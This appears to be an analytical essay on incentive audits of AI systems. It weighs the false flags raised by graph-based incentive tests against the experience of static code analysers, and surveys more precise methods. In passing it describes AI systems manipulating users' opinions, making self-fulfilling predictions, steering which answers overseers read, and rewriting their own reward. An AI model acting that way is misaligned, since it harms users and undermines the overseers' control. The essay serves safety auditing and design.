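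In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007; first published in 2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe how they made their analyser precise. They began with a control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that its alarms were false. They traced sample alarms back to where the analysis had lost information, then improved the analysis to keep it. One improvement typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because an imprecise result at one line spreads to the lines that depend on it. On their main 132,000-line program, the original analyser raised 1,200 false alarms, while the improved version raised 11, and only 3 on some versions of the program.

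*The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project's web page at École Normale Supérieure, reports that in November 2003 Astrée took 80 minutes on a PC to prove the Airbus A340's 132,000-line primary flight-control software free of run-time errors. Two years later, Cousot and colleagues reported no false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines. The longest program took just under 12 hours to analyze.

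Those figures come from the people who built Astrée, and they concern the kind of program they built it for. Souyris and Delmas, engineers at Airbus, give a user's account in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. They analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms, and adjusting some general settings reduced this to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a single function that estimates values between the entries of a table and divides by the gap between two neighbouring entries. In the table they examined, the gap was always greater than 1, but Astrée had lost the connection between the positions of the two entries, so it couldn't rule out a gap of zero. (The false alarm on b = x − z + 1 has the same cause.) The engineers told Astrée to analyse each position in the table separately, and the total fell to 11. One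 of the 11 was a true alarm, about an integer conversion whose result the C standard leaves to the compiler. The engineers eventually eliminated all the false ones.

Astrée is good evidence that an over-approximating test can give guarantees about large, complicated systems that people depend on. It is weaker evidence that false alarms are harmless, because its builders and users worked hard to eliminate them. Blanchet and colleagues accept imprecision when it makes extra work only for the machine, as when a compiler leaves a redundant safety check in a program. For verification, they estimate that a 5% false-alarm rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years of manual proof to resolve. Souyris and Delmas consider zero false alarms mandatory in industry because checking alarms by hand is slow and error-prone.

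Both groups could reduce false alarms without giving up soundness because they had the whole program. Rice had noted that special methods would exist for particular functions, and a better checker could use the program's text to establish that z equals x. The single-decision incentive tests are complete, so the diagram of an AI system contains no further detail that could rule out a false flag. An auditor who wants fewer of them has to find out more about the system.

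An auditor can rely on a graph test's clear for one variable before resolving its flags on others, because the clears don't depend on the flags. In this respect a graph test is easier to use than Astrée. If x could be zero and a program computes 1/x on two successive lines, Astrée warns only about the first, because its analysis treats the program as stopping at the error. A true alarm can therefore hide others, and Souyris and Delmas insist that engineers resolve every one.

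### "Sound" and "complete" in the two fields

Both fields describe their best results as "sound and complete". "Sound" means the same in each, but "complete" does not.

Cousot calls an analysis sound if no conclusion drawn from it is wrong about the real program. Likewise, a graph test is sound if it never rules out an incentive that is present in a model compatible with the graph. Both guarantees depend on assumptions. Astrée's results rely on its account of the C language and the machine, and on the ranges that users supply for the sensor inputs, while the graph test's results rely on the arrows being correct. Cousot similarly notes that model checking, which verifies a simplified model of a system, may be sound for the model but unsound for the system. Both guarantees are also narrow. Souyris and Delmas warn that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. Similarly, a system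 without an incentive to change a variable may still change it as a side effect.

Cousot calls an analysis complete if it can prove that a program meets its specification whenever it does. A complete checker would therefore raise no false alarms, but undecidability means that no automatic tool can be complete for all programs. For a graph test, completeness requires only that some model compatible with the graph have the flagged incentive, so the flag may be false for every system an auditor examines.

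In the range example, the alarm on b is false in Cousot's sense because b is always 1. By the standard used for graphs, the alarm would be justified if any program with x and z between 0 and 10 could divide by zero when it computes 1/(x − z + 1). A program that reads z from a second sensor instead of copying x could do this, because b is 0 when x is 3 and z is 4. The alarm is therefore justified by the graph standard, even though the program being checked can never divide by zero.

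An auditor from software verification who read that an incentive test was "sound and complete" could reasonably conclude that it had no false alarms. Koller and Milch do warn readers, calling the completeness half of their result "somewhat weaker".

Still, completeness in the graph sense helps the case for over-reporting, because each flag then marks a possibility the diagram leaves open, not a mistake made by a careless test. Together, the flags list exactly what the auditor would need further facts to rule out. This applies only where the test is complete, and it is not complete for every graph with several decisions.

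### What a test gains by ignoring the numbers

Auditors can use a graph test before anyone has measured anything. Carey notes that an auditor with abundant experimental data might compute the safety properties directly and would not need the graph, but auditors at the design stage seldom have such data. To measure how far polarising posts move opinions, the designers of a recommender would have to show such posts to people, which is the harm they want to avoid.

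The tests are also fast. Koller and Milch show that a computer can find every decision that is s-reachable from a given one in time proportional to the number of nodes, so mapping all strategic reliance takes time proportional to the square of that number. With 20 decisions, there are 380 ordered pairs to check, whereas the game tree has more than a million endings if each decision has two options and every play includes all 20. An auditor can therefore rerun the test after each change to the design. People still have to draw the diagram and review the flags, which probably takes far longer than the computation.

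A more important advantage is that clears can survive retraining. Retraining the system changes its policy, and a new population of users changes the functions, but neither affects a clear for an instrumental control incentive unless it adds an arrow. (A clear for a response incentive is less durable, since a retrained system might settle on an optimal policy that does respond to the variable.)

Conclusions based on numbers can be much more fragile. In the constructed recommender whose reward comes from real clicks a tenth of the time and otherwise from a frozen click model, the reward was 0.358 for calm posts and 0.346 for polarising posts. An auditor with those figures might have set aside the flag on the user's opinion, since the best policy was to show calm posts.

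Suppose the company then retrains the click model on newer data, and its prediction for polarising posts rises from 0.33 to 0.35. Polarising posts now earn 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.364, so they become the best choice. Their advantage depends on changing the user's opinion, because without the extra heat they would earn only 0.344. A change of 0.02 in one prediction has produced the behaviour the designers feared. The arrows in the graph are the same as before, and the graph test had already flagged the opinion before the retraining.

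Some updates do change the arrows in the diagram. If the company gives the recommender a record of earlier sessions, or trains the click model on users whose opinions the recommender has already shifted, the old diagram is wrong, and passing a test based on it no longer guarantees that the incentive is absent.

### Redesigns that remove a path

A false flag can still be useful, because it shows designers which path to remove. The flag on opinion is false, for example, if the company sets the share of real clicks to zero in a configuration file, so that the constructed recommender takes its reward only from the frozen model. The flag still points to a real weakness in the design, because the code that feeds real clicks into the reward remains and somebody could restore the incentive by editing one number. A diagram that covers every setting of the file must therefore keep the arrow from opinion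 to reward. Deleting the code would also remove the incentive, but it would remove the arrow too, and the test would then clear opinion whatever the other numbers are.

The predicted-clicks redesign also removes an arrow, the one from influenced opinions to the reward, but it needs a click model that doesn't reflect the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it were offered individually. Carey's later version defines the target more precisely as the clicks the user would give after viewing inert posts that left their preferences unchanged. Nobody can observe those clicks, because the real user has seen the real posts. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions, the clicks can be inferred from gradual shifts in users' behaviour over long sequences of interaction.

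Carey notes that researchers have proposed similar remedies for systems that might make self-fulfilling predictions or shift the data on which they will be tested. In each case the designers compute the reward as if the sensitive variable had a fixed value, so the system gains nothing by influencing it. Researchers call this a path-specific objective. It removes the incentive to influence the variable, but the recommender could still change opinions by accident. Carey says it is an open question, for all of these examples, when the sensitive variable is robust enough to unintended influence for the method to work.

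Designers can't respond to every flag in this way. In the undercutting market, the flag on the rival's price is false, but each seller's price does affect the other's profits, and no redesign of the pricing agent would change that. In other cases, the designers may want the incentive that the test flags. Carey considers a recommender whose users are drifting towards political extremism because of politically motivated content creators, not because of the recommender itself. Its designers could add a penalty for any movement of users' opinions away from a baseline, so that the recommender would suppress the extremist content. The penalty creates a new path from posts through opinions to the reward, and the path test flags opinions again. The flag is correct, since the recommender now has a reason to keep users' opinions close to the baseline. Designers who removed every path that the test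 flags would have to remove this safeguard.

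## The case that too many false alarms make an audit useless

The argument that over-reporting is safe assumes that someone examines every flag properly. If most flags are false, reviewers may waste their time on them or stop reading the results. Even if reviewers check every flag carefully, a test that flags almost everything gives the auditor little information, and an auditor who acts on a false flag may reject a good design.

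Nobody seems to have studied how auditors handle flags from incentive tests, so the evidence comes from programmers, who have received automatic warnings about their code for decades. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating False Positive Static Analysis Warnings*, surveyed 130 papers on false warnings. They write that developers who get too many lose patience, then ignore the warnings or drop the tool.

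### How programmers treat warnings

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers and watched most of them use a checker. All 20 thought such tools were worth using, but 14 complained about the output and 19 said the tools didn't explain their results well enough. One recalled a long list of warnings from FindBugs, a checker for Java, as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Some thought false alarms would be less of a burden if the tools presented them better. Another wanted to be able to record that a warning was harmless now but could matter later under certain conditions. The flag on the recommender that never uses real clicks is like this, since somebody could change the setting. The sample was small and everyone in it had already used these tools, so the interviews are better evidence of what annoys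 users than of how common those annoyances are.

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, asked Microsoft developers for the highest share of false warnings they would tolerate. The survey went to 2,000 randomly chosen developers, and 375 replied. Of those, 90% would accept a rate of 5%, but only 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%.

Other answers in the same survey show more tolerance for false alarms. When the developers had to choose, 50.7% wanted the tool to find more real problems even if it raised more false alarms, and 49.3% wanted fewer false alarms even if it missed real problems. Only 9% had used program analysis and then stopped, mainly because they changed teams, their team's policy changed, or they lacked a suitable tool. Developers' preferences are also a doubtful guide to which errors matter. Christakis and Bird classified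 256 serious failures in Microsoft's online services and found that 65% were reliability errors, yet the surveyed developers had ranked reliability ninth out of 13 kinds of problem they wanted a checker to find.

Coverity began selling a bug finder in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) write that a false-alarm rate above 30% easily causes trouble, and that Coverity aimed for less than 20%. They describe a vicious cycle in which users who distrust the tool label complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowers their trust further. If the first three or so reports are false, people tend to dismiss the tool altogether. An incentive audit could fail in the same way. An incentive that works through a long chain of variables is harder to explain than one that works through a single variable, and a weary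 reviewer would find it easier to dismiss.

Coverity dealt with false alarms by giving up soundness, so its tool could skip code that led to many of them. For many years the company also left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because users found the reports too hard to understand. This is good evidence that over-reporting drives customers away. But those customers were buying a list of bugs to fix, and Coverity never offered them proof that no others existed. An auditor who clears a system is offering something closer to proof, and so can't give up soundness as easily.

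Bessey and colleagues also found that managers could resent a better tool. One company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that the tool reported, then upgraded to a version that reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work. In an incentive audit, this kind of pressure would affect how the team draws the diagram. Adding a neglected arrow can produce new flags even though the system is no worse, and leaving one out can make flags disappear. If managers judge a team by its number of flags, the team has a reason to draw too few arrows, and the test is then no longer sound for the real system. Over-reporting could therefore lead to the missed incentives it was supposed to prevent.

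Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the fault is real (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*). It allows none of these in checks that stop code from compiling, and up to 10% in checks that comment on code under review. Google set these limits after several disappointing attempts to use FindBugs. In one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the tool's 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them but fixed only 640, because many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

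By this standard, a graph test has more false positives than its formal definition implies. The recommender that uses real clicks a tenth of the time has an incentive on the user's opinion, but its best policy is still to show calm posts, so its designers might reasonably do nothing about the flag. Sadowski and colleagues also report that engineers ignore some warnings because the bugs are possible in theory but don't occur in practice, and a graph test can only show that an incentive is possible in theory.

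Developers can also ignore warnings because they arrive too late, as Facebook found with a code checker called Infer. Its engineers first ran Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to developers, who acted on almost none of them, though the engineers believed that fewer than 20% were false. They then had Infer comment on each code change during review, while the author was still thinking about it. With the same analysis and false-alarm rate, developers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. For incentive audits, this suggests running the test while the designers are still choosing the reward, instead of giving them a list of flags when the system is finished.

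### Language models that sort the warnings

Wasted review would matter much less if a machine could do the reviewing. Researchers thought they had nearly achieved this before language models were good enough to help. Their classifiers used features such as a file's age and its history of warnings. In the best results, they found 96% of the useful warnings, and 98% of the warnings they picked were useful. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022), in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, traced these results to two mistakes. Some features contained the answers the classifiers were supposed to predict, and many warnings in the test data were also in the training data. In one project, removing the duplicates reduced the test set from 1,115 warnings to 21. After Kang and colleagues corrected both mistakes, the classifiers did not do substantially better than a rule that calls every warning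 useful.

Language models have since done much better on real industrial code. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software. Reviewers at Tencent had already judged 328 of them false and 105 real. Developers reported spending 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, so a single review of the false ones would take 55 to 109 hours. The most successful method combined a language model with conventional program analysis. The analysis works out which conditions would have to hold for the program to reach the error, and the model checks whether the surrounding code allows them. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, which would leave 7 to 20 of the 328. It also kept a high proportion of the real alarms. Every method tested averaged at most 110 seconds and 12 cents per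 alarm.

Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report more mixed results. They tested three language models on four sets of previously unseen warnings, which they had labelled by hand. They measured how well each model identified the false alarms by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect performance. The best models scored between 0.52 and 0.96, depending on the set. Having models debate each other, or having one model answer several times and taking the most consistent answer, mostly didn't help. Deshapriya and colleagues worry most about real warnings that a model labels as false, because developers will then ignore them without looking.

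For code, these results answer much of the objection about wasted review, at least for the kinds of warning the models handle well, and newer models will probably handle more kinds. But most of what a reviewer needs to judge a code warning is in the program, whereas the facts needed to judge an incentive flag are outside the diagram and may not be written down anywhere. A language model could read the recommender's configuration file and find that real clicks never enter the reward, but it couldn't find out how far polarising posts change users' opinions if nobody had measured it.

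A filter of this kind also weakens the guarantee that justified accepting false alarms. Suppose a model discards nearly all the false flags but also has a 5% chance of discarding each real one. In an audit with four real harmful incentives, it would discard at least one of them about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Human reviewers also discard real flags, and if Coverity's experience is a guide, they do so more often when most of the flags they see are false.

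### Small diagrams and specialist reviewers

A good reply to the evidence from programmers is that incentive diagrams are small and specialists review them. The recommender diagram has five nodes, and the test for instrumental control incentives flags two of them, including clicks, whereas Google's engineers had 9,473 warnings. For most programmers, a warning also interrupts some other task, but reviewing flags is an auditor's job.

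Some evidence suggests that specialists are more tolerant of false alarms. Umann and Porkoláb (2025), in *Why do or why don’t software developers use static analysis tools?*, reviewed six surveys of developers and found that false alarms and poor warning messages were leading complaints. The exception was a 2024 survey of 175 people who used security checkers. Those who changed their tool's settings turned checks on more often than off, which suggests that they cared more about missing a problem. This is indirect evidence, since 54% of the developers hadn't changed the settings at all. Facebook also treats specialists differently. Its security engineers can see every alarm from its security checker, but the checker comments directly on other programmers' code only for its most reliable categories of alarm. The Airbus engineers who used Astrée needed a guarantee, and they worked through all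 of its alarms.

The reply is less convincing when each flag takes a long time to check. Tencent's developers needed only 10 to 20 minutes to check an alarm because they could look at the code. An auditor might need to run an experiment on users for weeks to find out whether a recommender gains by changing their opinions. Twenty false flags could then delay a product more than a thousand false code warnings would. Some diagrams are also large, and with 20 decisions belonging to several agents, the test for strategic reliance can return up to 380 flags.

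### How much a flag changes the odds

Even a reviewer with unlimited patience learns little from a flag if the test flags most variables. In a hypothetical audit of 40 variables, 4 carry a harmful incentive. The test is sound, so it flags those 4. It also flags 24 others, where the system has either no incentive or a harmless one, and clears the remaining 12.

| | Harmful incentive | No harmful incentive | Total |
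|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Cleared | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Before the test, a variable chosen at random has a 10% chance of carrying a harmful incentive. A flag raises this to 4 in 28, or about 14%, and a clear result lowers it to 0, provided the diagram is right. A flag multiplies the odds by only 1.5, from 1:9 to 1:6, because the test flags all of the harmful variables but also two thirds of the harmless ones. If only one variable in a hundred were harmful, the same factor would raise the probability from 1% to about 1.5%.

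A figure of 14% is not unusual for automatic warnings, but programmers say they want a much higher one. In the data that Kang and colleagues examined, an average of 14.1% of FindBugs warnings were worth acting on, although they criticise the automatic rule that supplied those labels. In the constructed audit, 86% of the flags don't point to a harmful incentive. Because there are only four harmful incentives to find, two false flags would push the share of false flags past 30%, the level at which Coverity's troubles began. For a flag to have even a 50% chance of pointing to a harmful incentive, the test could flag only 4 of the 36 harmless variables.

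The clears are more useful because they reduce the number of variables the auditor has to examine by 30%, from 40 to 28. An audit report that listed only the flags would leave out most of what the test found.

Caution in drawing the diagram can make the test uninformative. A missing arrow can make the test wrongly clear a variable, while an unnecessary arrow can only add flags, so a careful auditor who is unsure about an arrow will draw it. Suppose all 40 variables come after the decision and before the reward, and the auditor draws every arrow that the order of events allows. Every variable then lies on a path from the decision to the reward, so the test flags all 40, and each still has the same 10% chance of carrying a harmful incentive as before the test.

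The theorems about the test still hold for a diagram with every possible arrow. The test is sound because it clears nothing, so it never clears a real incentive. It is complete because, for every flag, some model compatible with the diagram has the incentive. A test can therefore be sound and complete and still give the auditor no information. Both properties concern how well the test uses the diagram, and this diagram rules out only effects that come before their causes.

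A graph can reach this point with few arrows. A single chain of 41 arrows, running from the decision through each variable in turn to the reward, is enough to flag all 40. Or suppose that the 12 cleared variables form a chain that starts at the decision and stops short of the reward. A judgement about whether to include one doubtful arrow, from the last of them to the reward, would then determine whether the audit clears 12 variables or none.

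### Withholding the high school

Acting on a flag can mean giving up information that a system uses, as with the grade predictor that Everitt and colleagues describe. The flag is for a response incentive on race, which affects the prediction through the applicant's high school. Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive exists exactly when every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that a change in an applicant's race would change the prediction. They recommend removing the path from race to the prediction, which the university can do by withholding the high school from the system.

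In this example, however, the high school is the only useful input. The other input, gender, has no bearing on grades, so the redesigned system can do no better than predict the same grade for everybody, which doesn't help a university decide whom to admit.

Whether the university should withhold the applicant's school from the system depends partly on whether the flag is true. Suppose there are three schools. Half of the applicants went to East, whose graduates average 75 at university, and a quarter each went to North and South, whose graduates average 65. Race affects whether an applicant attends North or South, but not whether an applicant attends East. Both arrows on the path represent real effects, since race affects the choice of school and the school affects grades. If the system's reward penalises squared errors, the best prediction is 75 for applicants from East and 65 for everyone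 else. Changing an applicant's race could only move them between North and South, where the prediction is the same, so there is no response incentive on race and the flag is false. Withholding the school would give every applicant a prediction of 70, five points away from the average for their school, and would make the system no fairer to any race.

If race also affected who attends East, the flag would be correct. Some applicants would get a lower prediction because of their race, and the university would have to weigh that unfairness against losing its predictions. The diagram is the same in both cases, so an auditor who demands a redesign whenever the test raises a flag would demand one in both.

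### When to reject a design on a flag

To put a price on this, suppose that each of the 40 variables in the constructed audit belongs to a separate feature, which the auditor can approve or reject. Let H be the loss if a feature with a harmful incentive goes into use, and G the loss from discarding a good feature. If the probability of a harmful incentive is p, approving the feature costs pH on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p)G. Rejection is the better choice when

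H / G > (1 − p) / p.

For a flagged feature, p is 1/7 and the right-hand side is 6. Rejecting on a flag is therefore justified only if the harm would cost more than six times as much as a wrongly discarded design. Before the test, p was 1/10 and the threshold was 9, so the effect of the test depends on how bad the harm would be:

- If the harm costs less than six times a discarded design, the auditor should approve even the flagged features, so the test makes no difference.
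- Between six and nine times, the auditor would have approved all 40 features without the test and should now reject the 28 flagged ones.
- Above nine times, the auditor would have rejected all 40 without the test, and the clears rescue 12 of them.

Over-reporting is usually defended for severe harms, where missing a real incentive is much worse than raising a false alarm. In those cases the test is useful because it can rule incentives out, but it can't rule out any if the diagram includes every possible arrow.

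G is easy to underestimate. For example, if an auditor rejects a flagged penalty that discourages a recommender from letting its users drift towards extremism, G includes the extremism that the penalty would have prevented.

Auditors can often investigate a flag before deciding. Suppose that an investigation costs $10,000 and always gives the right answer, and that a wrongly discarded feature costs $140,000. The average cost of each choice for a flagged feature is then:

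| Harm if the incentive is real | Approve | Reject | Investigate | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $5,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | approve |
| $420,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | investigate |
| $8,400,000 | $1,200,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | investigate |

Investigating is cheaper than approving once the harm exceeds $70,000, and cheaper than rejecting as long as the investigation costs less than $120,000. Outright rejection is never the cheapest choice with these numbers, but it would be if the harm were large and an investigation were either very expensive or unreliable. In the last row of the table, an investigator who missed more than about 9% of real incentives would do worse than an auditor who rejected every flagged feature. If the harm were ten times as large, that limit would be just under 1%.

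Investigating all 28 flags would cost $280,000, or $70,000 for each harmful incentive found. If each harmful incentive causes $420,000 of harm, that is much less than the cost of approving all 28 features ($1.68 million) or rejecting them all ($3.36 million). But an audit that can afford only ten investigations would gain much less from the test. Ten flags chosen at random would include 1.4 of the four harmful incentives on average, compared with 1 if the auditor chose ten of the 40 variables at random without the test. The graph test can't help the auditor choose among the flags because it doesn't measure how strong the incentives are.

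## The case for a graph screen followed by more precise tests

An auditor can accept a graph test's clears, which hold whatever numbers are attached to the graph, and examine only the flags further. In the constructed audit of 40 variables, the auditor would accept the 12 clears and examine the 28 flags, only 4 of which mark a harmful incentive. If a more precise test removed 20 of the other 24 flags and kept those 4, half of the remaining flags would be worth acting on, instead of one in seven.

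Several more precise methods exist, though researchers developed some of them for other purposes, such as solving games faster. Nobody seems to have measured how many false flags any of them would remove from a real incentive audit. The case for them therefore rests on what an auditor can prove with each one and how much the auditor must know to use it.

### Narrower definitions

Researchers first reduced the number of flags by changing the definitions, which required no new information about the system. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues had only the two broad definitions, the intervention incentive (value of control) and the observation incentive (value of information). A year later Carey and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, objected that these definitions "overstate the incentives shaping an agent's policy". Besides the chess program's incentive on its opponent's immediate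 resignation, they cited a pilot who had an observation incentive on altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair.

The 2020 replacements count only what the system can influence or respond to. Carey and colleagues illustrate them with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Student illness affects attendance, which affects the results. Under the 2019 definitions, the lecturer has both incentives on illness, because preventing it or knowing about it in advance would help. Under the 2020 definitions, the lecturer has neither, because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill and the lecturer can't find out beforehand. The 2020 definitions still flag attendance, because putting the lecture online changes it.

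Both generations of tests use only the arrows, so this improvement required no extra data or computing time, but it made the results depend more heavily on the diagram being right. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a diagram only approximates reality. In the game Super Mario, for example, the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which a system could in principle use to rewrite its own reward. Auditors can use intervention incentives on variables that the diagram places out of reach to see what the system might do if it found a route the designers had missed, which they can't do with the narrower definition. Everitt and colleagues kept the broader pair of tests alongside the newer pair in their 2021 paper, so an auditor can run all four.

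The new tests are complete for graphs with one decision, so an auditor can reduce false flags further only by asking a still narrower question or by using facts that the arrows don't record.

### A separate diagram for each context

One such fact is when an arrow carries influence. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. If people trust the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and bankrupt the company. The system can therefore earn rewards by making its answers come true, and the path test flags the state of the world.

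Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2017 called a counterfactual oracle. After each question, the operators toss a biased coin. In read mode they read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not it is right. In reward mode nobody reads the answer. The operators wait to learn the truth, and then a machine gives the system 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A single diagram of this arrangement needs every arrow that carries influence in either mode, so the path test still flags the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues drew one diagram for each mode:

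| Diagram | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward | Path test on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes together | yes | yes | flag |
| Read mode | yes | no | clear |
| Reward mode | no | yes | clear |

Boutilier and colleagues had already worked out a systematic way to do this for probability networks. Normally each variable in a network has a table with a row for every combination of its parents' values. They replace the table with a tree that branches on one parent at a time and stops as soon as the remaining parents make no difference. The tree for the oracle's reward would branch on the mode first. In read mode it would stop there, with a reward of 0, and in reward mode it would go on to branch on the question, the answer and the world.

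To analyse a context, an analyst follows only the branches consistent with it. If a parent appears on none of those branches, the edge from that parent is vacuous. The analyst deletes all the vacuous edges and reruns the blocked-path check on the remaining graph. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound, meaning that if it finds two variables independent in a context, they are independent in that context under every probability distribution that fits the graph and the recorded vacuous edges.

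The procedure can still miss vacuous edges. Suppose the oracle's reward tree tested the answer before the mode, with a reward of 0 at the end of every read-mode branch. The arrow would stay because every branch would test the answer, even though the answer makes no difference in read mode. Testing the mode first fixes this case. Boutilier and colleagues note that no tree can represent some tables in their most compact form, and that no test of the tree's structure can detect an independence that depends on the numbers at the ends of its branches. These failures leave false flags in place, but they never lead the procedure to clear a real incentive. The method also can't help where every arrow carries influence and one choice is simply better, as in the undercutting market.

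To use this method, an auditor needs to know when each arrow is idle, but not how strong it is at other times. The auditor can often learn this from the system's design. Poole and Zhang (2003), in *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of a bank that asks loan applicants about the value of their home only if they own it. The bank's decision about applicants who rent can't depend on their answer, because the bank doesn't ask them. Boutilier and colleagues expect a lot of this structure in influence diagrams, because actions usually have effects only under certain conditions, though Poole and Zhang don't claim that it is always present.

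### The cost of checking every context

Checking one context takes little computation. Boutilier and colleagues' method reduces a tree to a given context in time proportional to the tree's size, and the blocked-path check is also fast. But the tree can be exponentially larger than the shortest description of the same table, and the number of contexts doubles with each two-way switch, so a system with 20 switches has more than a million contexts.

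No known precise test is fast in the worst case. Suppose a chain of variables runs from the decision to the reward, and each arrow carries influence only if at least one of three switches is in a particular position. The system has an incentive on the variables in the chain only if some setting of the switches makes every arrow work at once. Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem with no known polynomial-time solution. The plain path test is fast because it ignores the switches, but this also means it flags the chain even if no setting works.

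However, this difficulty doesn't weaken the guarantee that the screen clears nothing it shouldn't, because an auditor who runs out of time can leave the remaining flags in place.

### When clears from separate contexts don't add up

If the path test clears a variable in every context, and the system can't influence which context it is in, then the system as a whole has no instrumental control incentive on that variable. For example, the oracle can't influence the coin toss that sets its mode. In each mode, its effect on the world makes no difference to its reward, so it makes no difference on average either.

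Suppose instead that staff read the answers that look urgent and use the rest for rewards. The oracle loses 1 for a wrong answer in reward mode and nothing in read mode. When it estimates that its answer is more likely to be wrong than right, it does better by making the answer look urgent, and staff then read and act on its least reliable answers. Neither separate diagram contains this incentive, because each treats the mode as fixed.

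Tests that concern the best choice also require that the decision-maker can see the context. The automated hiring system described earlier sees an applicant's degree but not the applicant's temperament. Suppose an auditor draws one diagram for hard-working applicants and one for lazy ones. Hiring is best in the first case and rejection in the second, whatever rule the applicants follow in deciding whether to study, so the s-reachability test finds no reliance on that rule in either diagram. But the real system has to guess an applicant's temperament from the degree, which requires knowing the applicants' rule. An auditor who combined the two results would miss a reliance that the original graph had correctly flagged.

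### Chain event graphs

In a game, the players' earlier moves help determine the context for later ones. Crowley proposed replacing the payoff tables with trees. For the last payoff of the centipede game, three trees containing 21 probabilities replace the table of 64 rows. Chain event graphs go further and represent the whole game as one compressed tree.

One starts from the ordinary game tree and merges any points whose futures have the same options, probabilities and payoffs. Then one works backwards from the end, deleting every point whose branches all lead to the same place, since what happens there makes no difference. Each deletion can make earlier points identical or irrelevant, so the simplification continues back to the start.

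*A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* applies this to a contest between a government department and the provider of a website that radicalises vulnerable people. After each side makes an opening move, a radical group either cuts contact with the provider or increases its cooperation. The provider then posts false information, and the department decides whether to arrest a visitor to the site, who may reveal that the post is false.

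If the group has cut contact, the provider gets −10 and the department +10 whatever happens next, so the method deletes both sides' later decisions from those branches. If the group is cooperating, the provider gets +10 and the department 0 when the visitor reveals the truth; otherwise they get +30 and +10. In these branches, the method reduces the department's 32 separate decision points about the arrest to 2.

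An influence diagram can also be simplified to show that the visitor's first contact with the site doesn't affect which decisions are best. But it can't show that the false post and the arrest matter only while the group is cooperating, so a path test on the diagram would flag the later decisions' influence on the payoffs without that restriction.

The auditor needs much more information for this than for deleting vacuous edges. The tree must include every possible sequence of events, and seven two-way events produce 128 points. The auditor must also know which payoffs are exactly equal. In the website example, the payoffs that are equal after contact is cut are the provider's own and its estimate of the department's. The paper notes that the department might see things differently and end up with a different graph. If the department would gain 11 instead of 10 when the visitor told the truth,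 its decision about the arrest could matter, and deleting it would be a mistake.

### Observations that an agent can ignore

Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, simplify games using only the graph. They call an observation ignorable at a decision if at least one of the best rules for that decision doesn't use it, whatever the game's probabilities and payoffs and whatever rules apply at the other decisions. A blocked-path check identifies exactly these observations. Deleting their arrows into the decision can make other observations ignorable, so the procedure repeats until none remain.

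This procedure sometimes fails to remove observations that the agents could all ignore. In one of Milch and Koller's examples, a robot wants to eat at the same restaurant as a film star, who wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about it. The star can't safely ignore the sign because the robot might use it to choose, and the robot can't ignore it because the star might. Milch and Koller's new algorithm begins with no observations and adds back only those that would help. If neither agent uses the sign, neither would gain by starting to, so the algorithm leaves the arrows from the sign to their decisions out of the graph.

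Reducing a game can greatly cut the number of situations a player has to distinguish. In another example, landowners along a new road decide in turn what to build, and each can see everything already built further north. An owner in the tenth row could face over a billion different situations (3¹⁹), but in the reduced game no owner has to distinguish more than 27.

Milch and Koller prove that every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own rules. The proof requires that no agent's decisions depend on each other in a circle, as they can when an agent forgets what it did. For example, a forgetful star may want to choose the same restaurant on two nights without the robot predicting which one. The star could do this by basing both choices on the same private news. Using the news on only one night wouldn't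 help, so the algorithm never adds it.

Even when that condition holds, the result isn't enough for an audit, because an agent that can ignore an observation may still use it. Suppose the star no longer minds the robot and just wants the best food. The robot knows which restaurant is better but cares only about eating with the star, who can see where the robot goes. Both do well if the robot picks the better restaurant and the star follows. But if the star will follow either way, the robot does equally well by choosing at random, so the procedure deletes its knowledge of the food. The reduced game then no longer contains the outcome that both agents prefer.

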